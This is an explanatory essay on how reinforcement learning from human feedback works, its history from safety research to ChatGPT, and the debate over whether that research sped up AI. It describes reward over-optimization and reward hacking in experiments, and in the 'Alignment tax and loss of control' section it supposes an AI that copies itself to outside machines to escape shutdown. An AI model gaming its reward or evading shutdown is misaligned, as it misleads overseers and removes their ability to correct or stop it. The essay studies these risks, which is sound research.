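# How reinforcement learning from human feedback went from safety research to commercial core technology

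## How RLHF works and what makes research a public good

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Researchers who worried about the dangers of advanced AI developed it for language models and published how it worked. In November 2022, about five years after the early papers, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and said it had trained the model with RLHF (OpenAI, 2022). This history raises the economic question of what happens to research that anyone can use once companies find that they can earn money from it.

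### From predicting text to following requests

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, developers feed it a huge body of writing, most of it from the web, and adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

Nothing in that process teaches a model to answer requests. On a web page, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old could appear in a list of homework questions and sensibly be followed by more of them. Fortune (2022) used this request to illustrate the problem with GPT-3, the model OpenAI was then selling, which might well respond by writing similar phrases.

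The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a longer example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has only been pretrained, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the name George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began. The name was correct, but pretraining had not taught the model to stop after it. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training Llama 3.1 further, answered the same words with two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

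Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described the gap as a difference between the objective of predicting the next token on a web page and that of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Users could often get GPT-3 to do a task by wording the prompt carefully or including a few worked examples, so the model frequently had the ability, but they could not get it to perform reliably.

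### The three steps

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. OpenAI used the classic RLHF recipe for InstructGPT and then, with small changes in how it gathered data, for ChatGPT. The recipe has three steps.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors and trained on about 13,000 prompts at this stage, some from customers and some written by the contractors. For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Imitation teaches the question-and-answer format quickly, but the model learns to reproduce particular wordings, one token at a time, and gets no signal about which of two passable answers is better or which kinds of answer to avoid.

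The second step supplies that signal. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to one prompt, and people rank them. Ranking is often easier than writing a good answer, since someone who could not write a good poem can still pick the better of two. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the reward. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts.

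To turn scores into predictions, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person picks A. A gap of 1 in favour of A means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so choices that the model rated as unlikely change the scores most.

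The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction. A high reward therefore means "better than the alternatives people saw", not necessarily good. The formula also assumes that one scale fits everybody. If half the raters like short answers and half like long ones, the best-fitting difference between a short and a long answer is near zero, and the scores don't show that the raters disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their scale recorded the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

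Reinforcement learning is the third step. The language model receives a prompt and writes a complete answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each change small. The reward model replaces human raters during this stage, so the 31,000 prompts InstructGPT used for it had no human labels. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers, train a new reward model and repeat the process, as OpenAI did several times for ChatGPT.

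### Why a flawed reward gets worse under pressure

A model free to chase reward without limit would change into something very unlike its starting point. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard objective, which in simplified notation is to maximize

average reward − β × drift from π_ref

Here π_ref is the model after supervised fine-tuning, π is the model being trained, and drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that π gives. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized, so a small β allows more drift and stronger optimization.

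The objective has an exact solution. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another can no longer raise the total. That holds only when r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The new model's probability of giving a response is the old model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses sum to 100%.

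Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the first answer keeps its weight of 80, while the second's weight of 20 is multiplied by exp(2), about 7.4, to give 148. The second answer's share is now 148 out of 228, or about 65%. At β = 0.25, the factor is exp(4), about 55, and the share rises to about 93%.

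In the first case, the model stops at 65% because the objective is highest there. Without any change, it would get an average reward of 0.20 and no penalty. Giving the second answer every time would raise the reward to 1, but the drift of 1.61 would bring a penalty of 0.80, so the total would again be 0.20. At 65%, the reward is 0.65 and the penalty is 0.24, for a total of 0.41.

Suppose the reward model is wrong, and the second answer is a long, confident mistake that raters liked because it looked thorough. Before reinforcement learning, users saw this mistake one time in five. With the same scoring error, they see it about two times in three at β = 0.5 and more than nine times in ten at β = 0.25. An undeserved point of reward multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

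The problem is worse in real models than in the toy example, for two reasons. A real model can give an astronomical number of answers, so some will have scores that are much too high, and optimization makes those answers more likely. And as the model drifts, its answers become less like the ones people compared, so the reward model has less relevant data for scoring them. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty. Researchers call the result over-optimization and have measured it in experiments. OpenAI reported an example when it launched ChatGPT: the model was often too wordy, partly because trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. A larger β would have reduced such a fault, but it would also have weakened the effect of whatever the raters had got right.

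### Two senses of "RLHF", and its place today

Strictly, RLHF means reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human preferences. People also use the term more loosely for almost any training on human ratings, and in early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, they often used it for post-training as a whole.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, falls between the two senses. They turned the solution above around, so that it expresses the reward through the probabilities of the trained model:

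r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant for each prompt

The constant is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. In the worked example at β = 0.5, the difference is 0.5 × (log(0.65/0.20) − log(0.35/0.80)), or about 1, which matches the original difference in rewards. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. DPO uses human preferences and has the same mathematical objective as RLHF, but it is not RLHF in the narrow sense.

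A comparison between a raw pretrained model and a finished chatbot measures the effect of all post-training, including supervised fine-tuning. Attributing the whole difference to "RLHF" may be accurate in the broad sense of the term but very inaccurate in the narrow one.

Lambert divides current post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training (which includes RLHF and DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the third, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on code, so developers need neither human preferences nor a learned reward model. This removes the main weak point of RLHF, at least for tasks where a check exists, but there is no such program for judging the tone of a reply to a grieving customer. A check also covers only what it tests, so code can pass every test and still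 fail elsewhere.

RLHF has gone from being nearly the whole of post-training to being one established part of it. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples for imitation, about a million preference pairs and then some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. For R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a long run of verifiable rewards near the start of training and added preference-based reward models only in a final round. In a March 2026 lecture, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) said that computing power was generally moving towards verifiable rewards, while methods based on human preferences were still in use but developing more slowly and outside the industry's main focus. Lambert added that much of the "human" feedback now comes from AI systems, but was still calling RLHF a crucial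 tool in the July 2026 version of the textbook.

### Alignment tax and loss of control

Aligning a model means making it behave as people intend, which can take money and time or reduce the model's performance. Researchers call this the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found that after RLHF, their InstructGPT models did worse than plain GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning, without lowering the contractors' ratings.

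The alignment tax matters because developers choose whether to accept it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, says that developers are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes models worse at tasks people care about. A company that accepts the tax while its rivals do not sells a weaker product. If the tax is zero or negative, commercial interest favours alignment, at least for the behaviour that the technique improves.

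Many alignment researchers are concerned about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intent and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, a system that runs a company's servers might copy itself to outside machines before its operators order it to shut down, then keep working where they cannot reach it. A chatbot that insults a customer has also gone wrong, but the company can withdraw it the same afternoon. A method can be very good at preventing insults and do little to stop the runaway system, so evidence about one failure does not apply to the other without further argument.

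### Why firms tend to underfund research

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and nobody can easily keep others from using it. A streetlamp, for example, lights the road for everyone who passes, including people who paid nothing towards it. Published research is close to a public good. Any number of laboratories can use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit reward models, and a laboratory that publishes a paper cannot stop competitors from reading it.

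Research only comes close to being a public good, because using a method takes more resources than reading about it. A laboratory that wants to repeat the InstructGPT recipe still needs a pretrained model, computing power and people to rank answers. A firm can also choose not to publish a method, which keeps others from using it even though it would serve them just as well.

Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information and asked whether a competitive market would produce enough of it. Information often costs very little to pass on, so society gains most when everyone who can use it gets it free. But at a price of zero, nobody has a reason to pay for the research. Charging for the information also works badly, because any buyer can reproduce it and undercut the seller. Buyers also can't know what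 the information is worth until they see it, at which point they no longer need to buy it.

Patents and secrecy help only partly. Using an idea in a product tends to reveal it, and employees carry what they know to their next employer. Arrow gave the example of a laboratory that discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. Another inventor who then tests chemically related metals is building on that result, and no workable patent law could collect payment for every such use. Economists use the term "spillover" for the part of a project's benefit that goes to people who did not pay for it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) describes the same problem in applied industrial research, where other firms can "free-ride" on a discovery.

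A hypothetical project costs $10 million and would bring the firm $6 million and everyone else $30 million. Society would gain a net $26 million, but the firm would lose $4 million, so a firm that considers only its own returns would decline. Arrow added that research is risky and that firms can insure themselves against failure only imperfectly, which reduces spending further. A large corporation can spread the risk over many projects, but doing so would not bring it any of the $30 million that goes to everyone else.

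Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose results serve mainly as material for further research. It is harder to charge for an idea that leads to other ideas than for one that goes straight into a product, and its value is harder to foresee. Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he recalled arguing that universities and public laboratories are generally better places for basic research than business laboratories because they are more willing to make findings fully public. Openness matters, according to the essay's abstract, because the range of inventions that basic research makes possible is unpredictable but often large. Both economists concluded that the market alone would produce too little research, and Arrow wanted government or some other body outside the profit system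 to make up the difference. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on American government support for computing research, considered the objections to public subsidy and also supported it.

Nelson's later essay also corrects the early theory on a point relevant to RLHF. The 1959 paper relied on the idea that basic research proceeds with little thought of practical use. Nelson abandoned that idea after studying the transistor, and by 2006 held that most modern science, including computer science, belongs to fields that seek both understanding and solutions to practical problems. Such research can be profitable for the firm that does it, sometimes quickly, even while most of the benefit goes elsewhere. This is consistent with Arrow, who predicted that firms would spend less on research than would be best for everyone, not that they would spend nothing. In the invented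 example, a firm that expected $12 million for itself would go ahead at once, but it would still have no reason to count the $30 million when deciding how much more to do. A company's heavy spending on a piece of safety research therefore does not refute Arrow or show that the research gets as much money as it deserves.

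## From a safety proposal to ChatGPT, 2015 to 2022

### Learning from preferences before AI safety

People were training machines on human preferences long before anyone proposed it as a way to make AI safe. The Bradley–Terry formula dates from 1952. Search-engine researchers later fitted scoring functions to people's ratings of results, or to their clicks, and used the scores to decide what to show first. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), one of OpenAI's main papers on RLHF, traced its reward model to this work on ranking.

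Lambert names TAMER, a reinforcement learning method from the late 2000s, as one of the first that resembled modern RLHF. A person scored a program's actions, and the program learned a reward model from the scores and used it to choose what to do. A few years later, Riad Akrour and colleagues in France had people compare a program's attempts at a task instead of scoring them. Other researchers used human feedback to train the controller of a prosthesis, design animations and evolve pictures. Their aims were practical and unrelated to the risk of losing control of AI.

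These systems could handle only small problems. Akrour's group worked with simple simulated bodies and described possible rewards using hand-chosen features. With some other methods, the program learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which is impractical for a video game that takes thousands of hours of play to learn. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which Lambert treats as the primary reference for RLHF, Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's, and that their key contribution was scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. Safety researchers had taken an existing method, learning from preferences, and reduced the human effort it required enough to make it practical for modern systems.

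### Why Christiano wanted it

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, first wrote about the idea in 2015. He worried that AI systems might come to do most of the world's important thinking while pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. In a later interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

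Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) explains how this led to RLHF. The simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to produce highly rated actions. Christiano expected simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. The more ambitious schemes he had in mind for these problems also needed to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought such training was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they were not interested in the deeper difficulties. Getting the basic method to work would answer that objection and provide a component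 the ambitious schemes needed.

Christiano wrote this account to defend the research after ChatGPT had come out, so hindsight may have shaped it. But he had given much the same reasons in *Efficient feedback*, an undated essay on the website Arbital that proposes the method as future work. The essay considers how to train a system that answers questions. One way is to have the system imitate answers that people have written. But imitation gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one, and it doesn't teach the system to outperform people or to admit ignorance of something that any person would know. Another way is to have people score the system's own answers. But those scores apply only to that system's answers, and as it learns, it gives new answers that need new scores.

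Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the human ratings and using that evaluator to train the question-answering system, with both learning in parallel. Researchers now call the evaluator a reward model. He also thought that comparisons might work better than absolute scores, because the standard could rise as the system improved. He wrote that the expense of human feedback was already a serious obstacle to experiments on controlling AI.

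*Concrete approval-directed agents*, another of Christiano's essays on Arbital, describes one of the ambitious schemes. The system takes most actions without review but occasionally submits one to a human operator, who scores it. It learns to choose actions that would score well if reviewed, so it should also behave acceptably when no one is checking. A second system earns points for raising justified objections to the first one's proposals. AI assistants that work on the same principle are meant to help the operator judge proposals too complicated to assess alone. Christiano pointed out that anyone could write the code immediately, but that existing learning methods would not handle the scheme very well.

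Small amounts of charitable money supported some of this early thinking. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended $50,000 for Christiano's Berkeley project *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, which was to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if involved. The *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists Christiano among the institute's grantees. Elon Musk, who also co-founded OpenAI, backed the wider grant programme, which is described in *$11M AI safety research program launched* and funded 37 teams in its first round. An institute newsletter later reported that Christiano had joined OpenAI as an intern. He started there full-time in 2017.

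### A joint paper from two competitors

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaker that counted risks from advanced AI among its priorities, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI had first approached it about funding for safety research, but the grant was for general support, so nobody can say how much of it went to RLHF. OpenAI also had other significant sources of money. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, under which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee safety and governance.

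Open Philanthropy disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, were its technical advisors and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. While Amodei was at Google Brain, he and Christiano had also worked with Olah and others on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of practical research problems about accidents in machine learning.

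Christiano first considered testing the method with simulated feedback, in which a program stands in for the human judge, but Amodei persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. They worked with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and with Tom Brown, whom DeepMind (2017) listed among the OpenAI collaborators. OpenAI and DeepMind were competitors. Open Philanthropy considered them the two organizations that best combined leading AI research, top researchers and an explicit aim to build AI that would transform the world.

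Both laboratories presented the work as safety research when they announced it in June 2017. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* explains that getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to undesirable or even dangerous behaviour, so it would be safer if people did not have to write goals by hand. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind said it was working with OpenAI because safety research had to be open and collaborative for good practices to spread as widely as possible. If the laboratories wanted others to adopt the method, competitors' use of it was a benefit to them.

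Christiano and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. The program learned by trial and error but had no access to the score. A person watched pairs of clips of the program, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A reward model learned from these choices while the program was still practising, and the program was trained to maximise the reward that the model predicted. The researchers usually trained three copies of the reward model and asked people about the clips on which the copies disagreed most. To allow for mistakes, they assumed that people would answer at random 10% of the time.

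Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as robots trained on the true score. The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the program trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

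The more important tests involved behaviours that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in the game Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers gave the feedback themselves in all three tasks, so the results are weaker evidence that anyone could teach such behaviours.

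People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues put the figure at about 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version. They estimated that an Atari run used about $25 of computing and, at the American minimum wage, about $36 of human labour for 5,000 comparisons. Computing already cost nearly as much as labour, so further savings on feedback would not help much. The low cost overcame the old objection that human judgement was too expensive, but only for games and simulations. The Register pointed out in *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that more complex tasks, such as cooking a meal, would need more feedback and could be costly.

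The paper also reports an early failure of the method. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The researchers concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback as the program changes.

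### The first attempts with language

Christiano wanted to move to language models immediately. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with Alec Radford, the lead researcher on OpenAI's first GPT models, but it did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time, planning to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to train language models on human feedback.

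At DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues turned the approach into a research plan for making AI systems act as users intend, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). For tasks that people could not judge alone, developers would first use the same method to train AI helpers.

In March 2019, before Irving's team published, OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors. The nonprofit kept control, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Most of the staff moved to the company, and in July Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment. The published method remained free for anyone to use, but the company's investors now had a claim on profits from whatever its staff built with it. Open Philanthropy had no such claim because its three-year grant, which had not yet run out, was a gift.

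*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, September 2019) reported the team's first results. The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by today's standards. Workers hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI chose the best of four possible continuations of a text. The researchers then trained a reward model and used PPO with a penalty for drift, much as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT. They took the penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues.

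The method worked well for style. After training on 5,000 human choices, the model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% of the time for vivid description. For cheerful text, people also preferred its continuations 77% of the time to those of a model trained with an automatic classifier of positive reviews.

Summaries were harder. Trained on 60,000 of the labellers' choices, the model became what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source, skipping greetings and other preamble, in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The labellers preferred these copied summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

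Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found no unsupported statements in 26 of one kind and 29 of the other. But they doubted that labellers favoured copying only for its accuracy. Checking whether a summary copies its source is quick, and labellers in a hurry may have checked little else. The model had learned the labellers' preferences, which differed somewhat from what the researchers wanted. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on which of four summaries was best, but they agreed with the labellers less than half the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

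One night a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would probably have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt a production line.

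Ziegler and colleagues gave two reasons for using human feedback. They expected it to make language models more capable, especially in dialogue, where success is hard to define without the person taking part. They also expected it to help with safety, because schemes such as debate require people and AI systems to communicate in language. They published some of the human choices and the code for a smaller model. In similar academic work the same year, Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries, then used reinforcement learning to improve a summarizer.

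### Better summaries, and a warning

Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. In September 2020 Stiennon and colleagues published a follow-up that used larger models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and took much more care over the data. Previously, labellers judged the model's output while it trained, which made poor labelling hard to catch in time. Now the team collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and gave them regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on which of two summaries was better, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

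The team trained on Reddit posts with short summaries written by the original posters. People preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated the posters' summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries, but people preferred it about 65% of the time even after the researchers corrected for length. Although it had been trained to summarize only Reddit posts, it also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news.

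This is strong evidence that RLHF beat imitation of the available examples, but weaker evidence that it beats imitation in general. Stiennon and colleagues had spent thousands of hours of labellers' time on comparisons, while the imitating models learned from summaries Reddit users had already written. They said they could not afford a fairer test, which would have put the same effort into having people write good summaries to imitate.

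They also measured over-optimization directly. Using an earlier version of their reward model, they trained models with different values of β, the weight on the penalty for drift, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with the posters' own. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. With the most optimization, the summaries that the reward model rated higher tended to be the ones people liked less.

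The same thing happened when the team optimized summaries for ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the learned reward. The learned reward was therefore a better target, but optimizing for it too hard still made the summaries worse. A company can manage this problem in a product by stopping early and having people check the results. Those safeguards are less reassuring for the systems Christiano worried about, whose mistakes people might not be able to see.

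Stiennon and colleagues said that long-term concerns about misaligned AI were part of their motivation. They wrote that a false statement in a summary does little harm and is easy to spot, but that mistakes would probably become subtler and more dangerous as AI systems took on more important tasks. They also said the method would work for any task in which people could compare outputs, including dialogue, translation and answering questions, and warned that others could use it to make models more manipulative.

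OpenAI paid for the work, which was expensive for research of this kind. The reinforcement learning for the larger model alone took about 320 GPU-days, or one specialized chip running for most of a year. The team released 64,832 comparisons, along with code for running the smaller models. Another laboratory could now study the data and, if it had a large language model to train, repeat the method.

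### From the safety team to the product

In Christiano's account, the method seemed ready for production after the 2020 paper. Some members of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe ended up leading this effort, which split off into a separate team. Its main result was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made the default in its paid service for developers in January 2022. Lowe, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the InstructGPT paper, so they brought much of the knowledge with them. OpenAI also used customers' requests in the training that an outside laboratory could not have collected.

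The original team continued its safety research and began to study tasks whose results people need AI help to judge, such as summarizing a whole book, where a person can check a summary of each part without reading everything. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, took over. By then the work had two branches, one that used human feedback to improve a product and one on how to supervise systems that people could not easily judge.

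A third group formed when Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had both worked on the 2017 and 2019 papers, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company focused on AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, led its first funding round of $124 million in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022.

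Anthropic's first paper on the subject, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by Askell and colleagues (2021), argued for studying alignment by building an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers compared ways of training a model to tell good outputs from bad ones. Learning from rankings worked much better than imitation, and its advantage often grew with model size. When outputs were simply right or wrong, learning to tell them apart did about as well as imitation.

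In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues applied the full method to conversation. People chatted with the models, sometimes seeking help and sometimes trying to provoke something harmful, and picked the better of two replies. Anthropic retrained its models about once a week on the new choices. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, since a model can avoid all harm by refusing to help. For large models, the training improved scores on most standard language tests, so the researchers found little sign of an alignment tax. Anthropic published the comparisons but not the models. Lambert notes that the company later used RLHF extensively in early versions of Claude, its commercial assistant.

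DeepMind was also training assistants on human preferences. In 2022 it published papers on GopherCite, which supported its answers with quotations, and Sparrow, which held general conversations. All three laboratories had published work on chat or question-answering systems trained with RLHF before ChatGPT, so OpenAI's rivals already knew how such a product could work.

OpenAI, a capped-profit company with Microsoft as its main investor, launched and funded ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022. OpenAI named RLHF as the training method in its announcement, but it published no research paper on the new model and did not release the model or the conversations used to train it.

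## Whether the early research did more good than harm

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, to defend his work on the method from 2017 to 2020. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, replied that the work had made language models easier to sell and helped start a race between large companies. Both men worried about losing control of AI, and neither thought RLHF had solved that problem. They disagreed about how much the early research had sped up AI and what would have happened without it.

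### Christiano's defence

Christiano argued that researchers can make little progress on the harder problems of alignment until someone has built the basic solutions. Before RLHF existed, a researcher could predict that it would fail in some subtle way, but few people cared about a possible flaw in a system nobody had built, especially when existing models misbehaved in many simpler ways. Once the system works, researchers can test such predictions on it. He also thought the safety community had been taking weak arguments about future failures too seriously.

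More ambitious methods, such as debate and the 2018 plan by Leike and colleagues, also need many of the same parts as RLHF. Christiano thought both could plausibly align systems somewhat more capable than people. He also valued the engineering experience gained from working on RLHF. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replied that some of those plans were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants for the raters, and that engineers can build complicated things in small steps. He argued that the safety community would never learn to do this if it avoided anything useful to companies.

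On whether RLHF sped up AI, Christiano thought it mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

Christiano expected a delay to lead to a more abrupt jump later. Without RLHF, people would underestimate what language models could do and spend less on them. When they discovered their mistake, spending would rise quickly from a low base. He preferred that training the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a company that has spent only $1 billion can scale up much further and faster. He also expected researchers to do most of the useful safety work once they had systems close to being dangerous, so slower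 progress before then would help them little. He thought these effects cancelled most, but not all, of the benefit of delay.

Christiano did not defend all RLHF research. He wrote that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He wanted researchers to work on failures so rare or so costly that developers cannot wait for them to happen and then train them away. He also wanted them to study questions whose answers people cannot check, and models that appear to have information they leave out of their answers. Finally, he wanted them to produce small laboratory examples of the behaviour they feared most, such as a model that behaves well until it can overpower its supervisor.

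### Habryka's criticism

Habryka thought that RLHF had removed a bottleneck to selling language models. He saw it as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He doubted that training models to imitate example conversations could have replaced it, because good examples are laborious to produce and give developers less control over details. Developers needed that control to stop chatbots from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

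ChatGPT's success then set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka thought both companies were less careful than the laboratories that had been leading the field, and he expected their commitment to AI to make regulation much harder to pass. Another commenter was less sure, because large companies often support rules that they can afford to follow but smaller competitors cannot.

Habryka also said he had been warning people who worked on RLHF, or defended it, for two years that it would help companies sell AI. He recalled that Christiano had thought a large effect unlikely because, if RLHF were so valuable, people who cared only about making AI more capable would already have been working on it. Habryka said he might be misremembering. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF, and that his team had done so before it mattered much commercially.

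ChatGPT's success supports Habryka's warning only if RLHF caused much of that success. Christiano mostly credited the chat format, free and easy access, and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. Habryka later cited the troubled launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF, as evidence against that view.

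*The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, makes a broader complaint from outside the forum. It argues that alignment researchers are solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for" instead of preventing human extinction, and that valuing such products itself creates the conditions for disaster. Christiano's test for research would exclude some of the work the essay criticizes. But the 2017–2020 work passed his test and still helped sales, so the test does not resolve the complaint about speed.

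### What the estimates measure

Christiano and Habryka both put numbers on the harm. The numbers are guesses, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Who guessed | What the guess covers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI arrives a few days sooner |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI arrives 1 to 4 weeks sooner |
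| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | About $10 billion more investment in AI |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI arrives 8 to 16 weeks sooner |

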